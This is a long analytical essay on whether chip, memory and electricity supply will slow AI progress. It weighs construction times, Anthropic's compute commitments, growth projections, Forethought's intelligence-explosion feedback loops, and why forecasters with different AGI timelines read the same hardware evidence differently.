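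The two sides would probably disagree less if labs reported how much compute they use for experiments, separately from training and serving customers. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes compute allocation as one of three things the public should be able to track. If experiment compute had stayed on its earlier trend, Cotra's estimate of a large labour uplift would be hard to avoid, and a chip shortage would be a weaker reason to expect a slowdown. If experiment compute had risen along with AI's help, limits on chips would slow research more than METR's 80% suggests. Tadepalli draws that conclusion and favours regulation that restricts R&D compute. The same result would make chips more valuable to any lab trying to stay ahead.

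## What can be built before the forecast dates

METR saw no obvious bottleneck at Anthropic, but the company was still adding chips. Whether a shortage will slow research depends on how much hardware anyone can add before the forecast dates. For a 2027 forecast, that amount is almost settled, because most of the chips and power that AI developers will use that year already exist or are on order. Almost none of the hardware for 2035 or 2040 exists yet, so the amount available then will depend on the pace of construction.

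### Construction times

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that a gigawatt data centre, which draws about as much power as a million American homes, takes 2.1 years to build. A chip factory takes longer. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC broke ground on its first Arizona factory in 2021 and reached volume production at the end of 2024. New power stations can be slower still because they have to wait for a grid connection. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that American power stations completed in 2023 typically took almost five years to get from requesting a connection to commercial operation.

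Developers can avoid that wait by generating electricity on site. xAI, for example, used gas turbines to bring a 140-megawatt data centre online in 122 days (Ostrovsky 2026, *What you need to know about AI energy use*). But that is only a seventh of a gigawatt, and large gas plants are harder to build quickly. The policy newsletter Hyperdimensional describes years-long shortages of gas turbines, transformers and transmission lines.

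| Project | Time needed | Latest start for use by the end of 2027 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Power station with a grid connection | almost 5 years | early 2023 |
| Chip factory | about 3.5 years | mid-2024 |
| Gigawatt data centre | 2.1 years | November 2025 |
| 140-megawatt data centre with its own gas turbines | 122 days | end of August 2027 |

A developer who decides in December 2026 to build a gigawatt site will therefore probably open it in early 2029. The biggest sites of 2027 already appear in satellite images and building permits. The largest known data centre, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing capacity of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion to reach the equivalent of 3.7 million H100s by January 2028.

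Supply will still grow quickly in 2027, but mostly on a schedule that companies set in 2025 and 2026. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPU chips, shipped twice as much compute in the third quarter of 2026 as in the second, because it shipped 65% more chips and they were more powerful.

### What Anthropic has ordered

Anthropic's filings show when one lab's compute commitments fall due. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, put them at $895.4 billion in early November. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that an amendment on 10 November raised the total to $900.9 billion. Of this, $70.7 billion falls due in the 12 months after September 2026 and $451.6 billion before the end of 2030. The rest runs to 2045.

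Only 8% of the total therefore falls due before October 2027, but that is a lot compared with Anthropic's current spending. If its compute spending keeps growing fourfold a year from nearly $10 billion a quarter, the company will spend about $100 billion over the same 12 months. It has already contracted for roughly 70% of that, assuming nearly all the obligations are for computing.

It can get the rest at short notice, but this is expensive. The company went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to a loss of $567 million in the third, which Rijo attributes to $5 billion of short-term compute. A lab that needs chips within months has to rent existing ones, which leaves fewer for others.

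The world's supply of AI compute in 2027 is thus nearly fixed, but a single lab's supply is much less so, because top labs use only part of the total. Epoch AI finds that the compute used by Anthropic and OpenAI has been growing faster than the world's because they have been taking a larger share. In the short run, a shortage affects who has the chips more than how many there are, which supports the claim that hardware is an advantage more than the claim that it is a limit. But a lab can't keep growing this way for long, because one that starts with a tenth of the world's compute can get at most ten times as much by taking a larger share.

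About half of Anthropic's commitments fall after 2030, but that doesn't imply the company expects AGI to take that long. Data-centre owners and lenders want long contracts, and a lab that automates its research in 2027 will still need machines to serve customers in the 2030s. In April, for example, Anthropic committed more than $100 billion over a decade for up to 5 gigawatts of capacity from Amazon, according to Axios' *Anthropic bites back in the compute wars with Amazon partnership* (2026).

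Lenders have so far been willing to finance this. Epoch AI traced nearly $50 billion of debt behind Anthropic's buildout, much of it arranged in early 2026 before the company's revenue rose sharply, and concluded that finance was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. But in June, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected that capital spending at the large cloud companies (Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle) would overtake the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. They would then have to fund further growth partly with borrowed money or savings.

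### Shortages of chips and memory

Demand for AI chips still exceeded supply in November 2026, according to Epoch AI, even though some rental prices were falling that month. Memory has been scarce too. In October 2025 the Korean manufacturer SK Hynix said it had already sold its entire 2026 output, so buyers could get extra memory from it that year only if another customer gave some up.

The shortage affects AI labour and experiments differently. Over the past year, the world's AI compute grew 2.6-fold, but its capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold. Epoch AI calculated the second figure with an index that also counts memory and the connections between chips, because an agent's speed depends on both. A lab's supply of AI agents that can do research may therefore be growing faster than its supply of compute for their experiments. How much this speeds up research depends on how well the extra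 agents can make up for a shortage of experiments.

Customers have also been using the added capacity. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in June that demand for AI output appeared to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce it.

### What eight more years of growth would take

If AI compute tripled every year, there would be 3 times as much after one year and about 6,600 times as much after eight. Epoch AI finds a lower recent rate, with the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter growing about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. If growth is steady, the total stock grows at the same rate and would be about 1,500 times as large after eight years.

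Chips also become more efficient, so power and spending grow more slowly than compute. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* estimates that energy efficiency improves by roughly 40% a year and that AI data-centre capacity was about 30 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Performance per dollar has improved by 49% a year since 2023, and capital spending on AI is approaching $1 trillion a year. If those improvements continue, three growth rates have very different consequences.

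| Growth in compute per year | Compute after 1 year | Compute after 8 years | Power after 8 years | Annual spending after 8 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5× | 1.5× | 26× | 52 GW | $1 trillion |
| 2.5× | 2.5× | 1,500× | 3,100 GW | $63 trillion |
| 3× | 3× | 6,600× | 13,300 GW | $270 trillion |

*Starting from 30 gigawatts and $1 trillion a year.*

The world now generates an average of about 3,500 gigawatts of electricity and produces goods and services worth about $120 trillion a year. Tripling every year would require nearly four times the world's electricity and more than twice its output. Even the measured rate would take most of the electricity and half the output. Neither rate can last eight years unless chips improve much faster than they do now or AI makes the economy much larger.

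The slowest growth rate in the table is roughly what constant spending would buy. A forecaster who expects AGI in 2035 therefore has to say whether compute will have grown 26-fold or 1,500-fold by then, which differ by a factor of 60. After one year, the same two growth rates produce amounts of compute that differ by a factor of only 1.7. An argument about construction can therefore decide a forecast for 2035 but be almost irrelevant to a forecast for next year.

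Limits on funding would probably slow growth before physical limits do. If annual spending grew 2.5-fold a year, it would reach about $8 trillion after four years, or nearly 7% of today's world output. In the first quarter of 2026, investment in computing infrastructure was 1.4% of American output, already double its earlier share. AI revenue might cover such spending, but it would have to arrive soon, as Erdil argues.

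The largest training runs will probably slow down too. Their compute has grown fivefold a year since 2020, twice as fast as the compute in new chips. If the largest run used 1% of the world's AI compute today and both trends continued, the largest run would need all of the world's AI compute within seven years. Epoch AI points out that top labs' growth would then depend on how fast the world builds chips.

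### Whether energy is the main bottleneck

*The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, makes a strong version of the energy argument, calling electricity the "most acutely binding constraint" on American computing capacity. It also stresses the importance of getting power to new data centres quickly.

The best evidence comes from American power grids. According to the magazine Works in Progress, the operator of the main Texas grid expects to be short of power in summer 2028. In 2025 the country's largest grid, PJM, couldn't buy enough future generating capacity to meet projected demand. Ostrovsky also reports that a lack of grid connections has delayed AI companies, which is why many have turned to gas turbines.

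Ostrovsky estimates that AI currently uses a few percent of American electricity, less than lighting or air conditioning. If the trend continues, though, American AI data centres could need 100 gigawatts by 2030, close to the average of 120 gigawatts that all of American industry used in 2025. The global forecasts are less dramatic. In one International Energy Agency scenario cited by Our World in Data, data centres of all kinds use 3% of the world's electricity in 2030, about half of it for AI.

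The usual reply is that electricity is cheap compared with chips. Epoch AI estimates that a 1.1-gigawatt data centre in New Carlisle, which Amazon built for Anthropic, cost $35 billion. If the site lasts five years, that is $7 billion a year. Running it at full power all year would take about 9.6 terawatt-hours, which would cost roughly $580 million if electricity costs $60 per megawatt-hour. If that price doubled, the total annual cost would rise by only about 8%.

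Developers care so much about delay because, on the same figures, leaving the site idle for a year would waste $7 billion, twelve times its annual electricity bill. They can therefore afford to pay several times the normal price for power that arrives sooner. This is a good argument against the view that expensive electricity will stop AI, but it is weaker against the shortage of turbines and transformers, because paying more may only take equipment from another buyer until manufacturers expand their factories.

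Data centres could also make better use of existing power stations. Grids need enough capacity for the hottest afternoon or the coldest night, and much of that capacity is idle the rest of the time. Ostrovsky cites an estimate that American grids could free 76 gigawatts if data centres cut their annual energy use by 0.25% by partly shutting down at peak times. For one data centre, that equals switching off completely for 22 hours a year. But Ostrovsky notes that data centres would already do this if it were easy.

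The size of a single site is a separate problem. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) projected that the leading system of 2030 would need 9 gigawatts of power and $200 billion of hardware. The largest American power plant can produce only about 7 gigawatts. A developer could train one model across several linked data centres, so this limit alone is unlikely to stop a large training run.

China connected 429 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, about ten times as much as the United States, according to an analyst quoted by the Delaware Valley Journal. Most of that was wind and solar, which produce well below their maximum on average, but the coal and gas plants alone came to 54 gigawatts, more than all the world's AI data centres could draw at the end of 2025. Fortune (2025) quoted a post by an expert on Chinese technology who had toured the country's AI hubs and said people there treated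 energy as a "solved problem".

Even so, the International Energy Agency estimated that the United States accounted for 45% of data centres' electricity use in 2024 and China for 25%. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, according to Epoch AI. China has plentiful electricity but not the largest data centres, so energy can't be the main bottleneck everywhere.

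In the United States, energy is most likely to matter for forecasts that fall around 2028 to 2030. Developers opening a large site in 2027 have mostly arranged its power already, and utilities have time to build new power stations for 2035. Between those dates, some data centres may be finished before the grid can supply them. In Live Science's *Computing power is no longer the AI bottleneck*, the economist Juan Arismendi-Zambrano similarly describes local bottlenecks caused by fast construction and doubts that the world as a whole lacks electricity. But if compute kept growing 2.5-fold a year until the mid-2030s, AI would need most of the world's present electricity supply, and utilities could not meet that demand just by charging more.

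### AI that improves the supply of chips

All these projections assume that people will keep designing chips and building factories at about today's pace, but AI could change that. In Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill add two slower feedback loops to the familiar one in software.

In the chip-technology loop, AI does the research and design work of companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML, which makes the machines that print chips. Better chips then run more capable AI, which designs still better chips. The loop needs no new factories, but manufacturers need many months to introduce each new technology in existing factories and produce a large stock of chips.

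In the chip-production loop, AI and robots build and run more factories, and mine and transport the materials. This loop is the slowest because a new factory takes years to build. It also depends on advanced robots, an area where AI has progressed relatively slowly. By comparison, the main delay in the software loop is training a new model, which takes about three months.

| Loop | Main delay | Chance that it accelerates on its own | Room for growth in effective compute |
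| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Software | months | about 50% | about 10¹² |
| Chip technology | many months | about 65% | about 10⁶ |
| Chip production | years | about 80% | about 10⁵ on Earth |

*Forethought's rough estimates, which ignore obstacles such as regulation and war.*

The slower loops are more likely to accelerate because their returns seem to diminish less. Forethought estimates that each doubling of research inputs for computer hardware has produced about five doublings in calculation per dollar. This is an r of about 5, compared with a central estimate of 1.2 for software. The hardware figure would be lower if it counted only cognitive work and excluded laboratories and equipment, and it would fall further as chips approach physical limits, which Dettmers would say they have nearly reached.

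Production could accelerate for a simpler reason. If robots can make everything a chip factory needs, including more robots, then doubling the number of robots can double output. Any improvement in the robots then makes each doubling faster than the last, unless raw materials become much harder to get.

These loops come too late to support a 2027 forecast. If AI took over chip research at the start of 2028, a design that existing factories can make might reach data centres in 2029. A factory begun at the same time would open in the second half of 2031 if it took as long as TSMC's first one in Arizona. AI might shorten these delays, but people and machines would still have to do a lot of physical work.

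By 2035, however, both loops could have had years to run. Someone who thinks AI will automate research in 2027 therefore shouldn't project the hardware of 2035 from today's construction rates. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill think better chips and more factories could eventually provide 10¹¹-fold growth. That estimate could be far too high and still leave room for the 1,500-fold growth that looks unaffordable in the earlier table.

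They also describe a case in which both camps would be partly right. Software improves very quickly at first but slows after a gain of about 1,000-fold. Progress then depends on chips and factories, as the infrastructure-centred view expects, except that AI designs the chips and eventually builds the factories. In another scenario, the software and chip-technology loops are too weak to accelerate progress. An explosion still happens, but it starts at about the pace of 2020–2024 and becomes fast only as AI and robots expand production.

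Who gains also depends on which feedback loop matters most. Forethought expects that an intelligence explosion driven by software alone would happen first in the United States and concentrate power among the owners of AI chips and algorithms. If progress also needs better chip technology, companies in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands would gain too. If it needs many more factories, China and the Gulf states could have an advantage because they have strong industry and looser regulation. In that case, an American lead in chips in 2027 would matter less than it appears to, unless the United States could also build factories quickly.

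## How far timelines explain reactions to hardware arguments

Two people can accept the same figures on chip factories and power stations and still disagree about what follows. The obvious explanation is that they expect AGI at different times, but their beliefs about compute might instead shape when they expect AGI. Their jobs, investments and colleagues might also shape both.

### When the date changes what a shortage means

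Daniel Kokotajlo thinks it slightly more likely than not that AI research will be automated in 2027. If the American grid can't supply new data centres between 2029 and 2032, the shortage will probably come too late to affect that automation.

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how well people predict, runs a panel of AI experts who mostly expect a much longer wait. FRI's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that in spring 2026 the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. (FRI's AGI has to beat a 90th-percentile professional at nearly all the non-physical work in every desk-based occupation, at no more than five times the cost.) If the panel does agree, the median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039, which makes the overall chance of AGI by 2039 about 20%. Someone with that forecast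 could agree with Kokotajlo about the grid and still expect the shortage to come well before AGI, early enough to delay it.

Lee and Thompson make a similar connection in their case for selling chips to China. They write that if you imagine AGI as a "machine god", it is understandable to think the race is about who builds the best model. But the case they give against sales rests on China's use of AI for weapons, surveillance and hacking and doesn't mention self-improvement, so someone who expects AGI in 2050 could accept all of it.

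People with similar timelines also reach different conclusions. Dario Amodei expects very powerful AI within a year or so and wants tighter export controls. Kokotajlo expects it just as soon, but in a November discussion he and Ege Erdil agreed that the United States should stop antagonising China if it will need a treaty on superintelligence. Erdil's median for full automation is 2040, as Patel reports. A government could restrict chip sales and still negotiate, so these positions don't strictly conflict. But people who agree that the next few years matter because timelines are short can still disagree about whether a lead over China or an agreement with it would be safer.

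### When a view of compute produces the date

Erdil's AGI timeline is the clearest example of one that depends on a belief about compute, because he and Kokotajlo disagree mainly about how likely a software intelligence explosion is.

That probability has a large effect on a person's median date for full automation. Anyone who gives an explosion more than a 50% chance by the end of 2029, and thinks it would lead to full automation, must have a median before 2030, whatever they believe about power stations. Erdil gives it at most 20%, so slower routes must add at least 30 percentage points before he reaches 50%. He thinks those routes depend on more chips and the money to buy them, so his median is much later.

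Written explanations from FRI's panel fit this pattern. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) analysed the forecasts of 339 experts and the reasons they gave. Many of those who expected rapid progress by 2030 mentioned a self-improvement loop. Those who expected slow progress often cited training data and the cost of compute, and one of them expected energy to be "the chief bottleneck to AI progress". However, these reasons don't show which belief came first. Someone might settle on a distant date because rapid change sounds absurd, and only then think of energy as a constraint.

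The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which FRI ran in 2022, offers a better test because it asked about compute and dates separately. Experts and superforecasters predicted threats to humanity, and some of their answers could serve as inputs to Epoch AI's Direct Approach, a model that estimates when developers will have enough compute for transformative AI (roughly, AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did). *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* found that, with these inputs, the model gave earlier dates than the forecasters did when asked directly. Their views on compute therefore did not determine their timelines. They may have distrusted the model, or expected something other than compute to cause delay.

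The Forecasting Research Institute has since surveyed its panel about both hardware and AI research. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* covers the survey, which was run in late 2025 and designed partly to study self-improvement. The median expert expected the world's largest data centres to have 92 gigawatts of capacity by the end of 2030, up from 36 in 2024. Superforecasters expected 86, but the difference was not statistically significant. The panellists' explanations differed sharply, with some attributing the construction to a bubble and others expecting AI agents to earn companies far more money.

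In spring 2026 FRI also asked what would enable or block AGI by 2040. Comparing each panellist's answer with their predicted date for AGI would show how closely the two beliefs are correlated. Asking the same people again after unexpected news about chips or software would help show which belief changes first.

### Interests and colleagues

Several parties to this debate each have some reason to prefer a particular conclusion. Nvidia sells chips, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares when METR assessed it. Safety organisations may find it easier to raise money when danger seems close, and critics of the industry may lose readers if they concede that its claims were right.

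A vested interest predicts what people want to happen to chips better than it predicts when they expect AGI. Nvidia benefits if customers think hardware is scarce, but also if they think AGI is near and rush to buy. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said that AGI has arrived and still wants to sell chips to China.

Murphy and colleagues' data also give little support to a simple version of the professional explanation, in which experts disagree because they work in different fields. They compared computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists on questions about AI progress. Only 32 of 408 comparisons (7.8%) showed a statistically significant difference, when chance alone would produce about 5%. Yet the experts disagreed a lot as individuals. Differences between them accounted for 51% of the total variation in forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty accounted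 for the rest.

These categories are broad, so an engineer at Anthropic and one at a company that only uses AI may both count as industry staff. The groups were also small enough that Murphy and colleagues could have missed real differences between them. The panel expected much slower progress than the heads of the leading labs, who have the most money at stake and can see the most unreleased research.

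Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, argues in *Where I stand on RSI* (2026) that the competitive culture of San Francisco and its frontier labs amplifies any worry about AI. He remembers loud warnings in 2023 and 2024 about dangers that did not arrive when predicted.

Lambert (2026), in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, offers an explanation based more on evidence than on culture. He suggests that lab researchers expect AI to overtake them because they see how quickly it is improving at engineering. He agrees that models will be superhuman at programming large clusters of GPUs within a few years, but he expects this to make experiments easier without making the models very different in kind. If he is right, the researchers are extrapolating too far from real progress.

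People's interests also don't always predict their views. Zvi Mowshowitz owns Nvidia shares and opposes its sales to China. Erdil works at Google DeepMind and expects AGI much later than Kokotajlo, who works at a non-profit. When Benjamin Todd argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, many readers accused him of believing AI companies' hype. Todd has since checked his predictions and found that progress was faster than he had predicted.

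### An illustration in probabilities

Even people with no stake in the outcome could read the same hardware news and still disagree strongly. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose that either a software explosion is coming or a lack of compute for experiments will prevent one. Researchers at a lab then report that they are short of compute. This report is 70% likely if an explosion is coming, because busy AI researchers would use a lot of chips, and 90% likely if a lack of compute will prevent one.

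Someone who starts at 80% for the explosion multiplies 0.8 by 0.7 to get 0.56, and 0.2 by 0.9 to get 0.18. The explosion's share of the total is 0.56 ÷ 0.74, or about 76%. For someone who starts at 20%, the same calculation gives 0.14 ÷ 0.86, or about 16%. Both have understood the report correctly and moved towards the view that compute binds, but they are still about 60 percentage points apart.

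A different observation could bring their views much closer. Suppose a lab's experiment compute stayed on its old trend but its research became twice as fast. If that is 60% likely when an explosion is coming and 10% likely when compute limits progress, the doubter should then consider an explosion more likely than not.

| Evidence | Person who starts at 80% | Person who starts at 20% |
| --- | --- | --- |
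| One report of a shortage | 76% | 16% |
| Six independent reports of a shortage | 47% | 5% |
| Research doubles without extra experiment compute | 96% | 60% |

*Illustrative probability of a software explosion after each kind of evidence.*

The six reports have to be independent. If six newsletters repeat one researcher's complaint, readers should count it once.

The interests of whoever makes a report affect how strong it is as evidence. If a lab that wants investors to pay for chips would complain of a shortage in either case, its complaint shouldn't change anyone's beliefs. People can also disagree about the 70%. Someone who thinks an explosion would make chips desperately scarce might raise it to 95%, and the report would then slightly strengthen their belief in an explosion.

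### Who changed their minds in November 2026

Dwarkesh Patel's forecast changed a lot in 2026, and he has publicly explained why. In his June 2025 essay *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, he described continual learning as a huge bottleneck because models didn't keep learning on the job as people do. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he called himself "moderately bearish in the short term". He wondered why people with short timelines were so keen on training models with tasks that a computer can check, since an AI that learned as people do would not need such training.

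On 13 November 2026 Patel wrote that AI would match the best human researchers at AI research within a couple of years at most, and possibly within months. He cited METR's report and the labs' own figures on their use of AI, but progress in mathematics also mattered a great deal to him. Two years earlier he had asked Amodei why models that knew so much did not make discoveries by connecting different fields. According to Patel, the models of 2023 could not reliably add four-digit numbers, and by autumn 2026 an OpenAI system had solved one of the Millennium Prize problems in 88 hours.

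None of this evidence was about hardware, and Patel did not decide that his old objection was wrong. When a reader asked if he had a "real job" where he used AI, he answered that AI systems are still worse than people at almost everything. But he now thinks that AI which is unusually good at machine-learning research could find the missing methods. This is a reasonable response to his particular doubt. Someone who doubted short timelines because of electricity had less reason to change their mind, since automated researchers can't supply power stations nearly as quickly as they might find new methods.

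Patel's case also separates timelines from views on chips, because he could argue against selling chips to China without expecting superintelligence soon. He did so in April, if only as devil's advocate, when he still expected it to take most of a decade. Colleagues may also have influenced his new forecast, since he thanks Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, for working with him on much of the essay.

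In response to METR's report, Tom Davidson changed his forecast date much more than his view of compute. Erdil's median was still 2040 three weeks after the report. This is consistent with his reasons for that forecast, because METR had studied a company that was still adding chips.

Salvaggio was unmoved for reasons that have little to do with chips. He pointed out that Anthropic had commissioned the report and redacted its most useful evidence, that METR has close ties to the industry, and that the share sale was imminent. He also cited an experiment in which AI agents tackled the research questions of unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, without seeing the papers. Human researchers graded the results. The agents managed the engineering but did very badly at the rest, often continuing with approaches that had plainly failed. This is good evidence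 that those agents could not do research alone, though it doesn't contradict METR's finding that AI makes human researchers faster.

Mowshowitz complains of the opposite, that people should have reacted months earlier to what the labs were already saying. *Monday AI Radar 23*, a newsletter from the spring, reported that Anthropic thought it might fully automate its AI research as soon as early 2027 and that OpenAI was aiming for March 2028. It added that too few people, even in AI circles, had paid attention.

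His complaint is right about anyone who expected METR to confirm the labs' statements. Suppose someone gives SAR a 40% chance by 2028 and would raise this to 60% if METR found a doubling. If they were already 90% sure that METR would find one, they should have been at 54% or higher before the report (0.9 × 60%). A large change is consistent only if the result was a surprise. The AI Futures Project's model had not predicted the result, but Mowshowitz would answer that the model had been overconfident.

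Those who waited have a fair defence. A company about to sell shares might say its research is speeding up whether or not it is, so outside confirmation is worth more than another statement from the company. But METR relied on Anthropic's data, so its confirmation was only partly independent.

### Studies of forecasters who disagree

Before most of the present evidence existed, FRI tested whether discussion could settle such disagreements. In April and May 2023 it brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics. It published the results in 2024, and the journal version is *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, 2025). The worried group, all specialists in relevant fields, put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, while the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. The two groups exchanged a great deal of information and arguments,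 but neither changed its estimate much.

The groups' odds differed by a factor of about 200. The shortage report in the illustration changes the odds by a factor of only 1.3, so it would take more than twenty independent reports of that strength to close the gap. But part of the disagreement was about timing. According to 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024), even some of the sceptics saw a real chance of catastrophe within the next 1,000 years.

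The Forecasting Research Institute has also checked which forecasters were right about the near future. Of the 172 questions in its 2022 tournament, 38 now have answers. *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that, on four measures of AI progress, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, while specialists had given them 24.6%. For example, superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025.

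The same people were too optimistic about physical technology. Specialists expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed about 0.01 million tonnes that year, while specialists had expected 0.60 million and superforecasters 0.32 million. Two green technologies are a small sample, and data centres have much richer customers. Still, these errors suggest being wary of confident predictions of fast construction as well as of slow progress in AI software.

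These results also don't show whose long-run forecasts to trust. Superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate across all the resolved questions, and the Forecasting Research Institute found no correlation between accuracy and beliefs about existential risk.

More recent forecasts have also underestimated AI progress. In late 2025 FRI's median expert expected the best AI to score 33% on a very hard programming benchmark by the end of 2030, and GPT-5.2 reached that score soon after the survey closed. In spring 2026 the experts' median forecast for METR's time horizon at 80% success was 3.4 hours by the end of the year. METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview before the survey closed.

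A survey of people more interested in short timelines did better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes the survey as a way to track something like the worldview of *AI 2027*. According to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, the survey's participants were about right on benchmarks but underestimated how fast AI companies' revenue would grow. Revenue pays for chips, so someone who makes the same error and thinks a lack of money will slow the growth of compute may expect the slowdown too soon.

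### Errors open to each side

People with short timelines can come to treat every shortage as temporary. Many shortages have been, but a two-year shortage is effectively permanent for a forecast that ends in 2027. Saying that better software will get around the shortage doesn't help either, because that is the claim in dispute.

They can also count the same evidence more than once. Patel, Davidson and the AI Futures Project all changed their forecasts in November, partly because of METR's report. Suppose that report is three times as likely if an intelligence explosion is coming. Someone who thought the chance of an explosion was 20% should move to 43%, but counting the report three times, once for each forecaster's reaction, would take them to 87%.

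People who emphasise infrastructure can make the opposite mistake and treat every shortage as final. If someone predicts that chips, then memory, then power will stop progress, but gives no dates, no amount of progress can prove them wrong. Naam avoids this better than most sceptics. He says how much stronger the self-improvement loop would have to be, and admits that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he "could well be next".

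Both sides can also trust a company only when it agrees with them. A sceptic might dismiss Anthropic's account of faster research as advertising for its shares but accept the warning about scarce compute in the same prospectus. Someone with a short timeline might do the reverse. The company had reasons to publish both statements, so each needs checking against other evidence, such as how much compute its researchers had for experiments.
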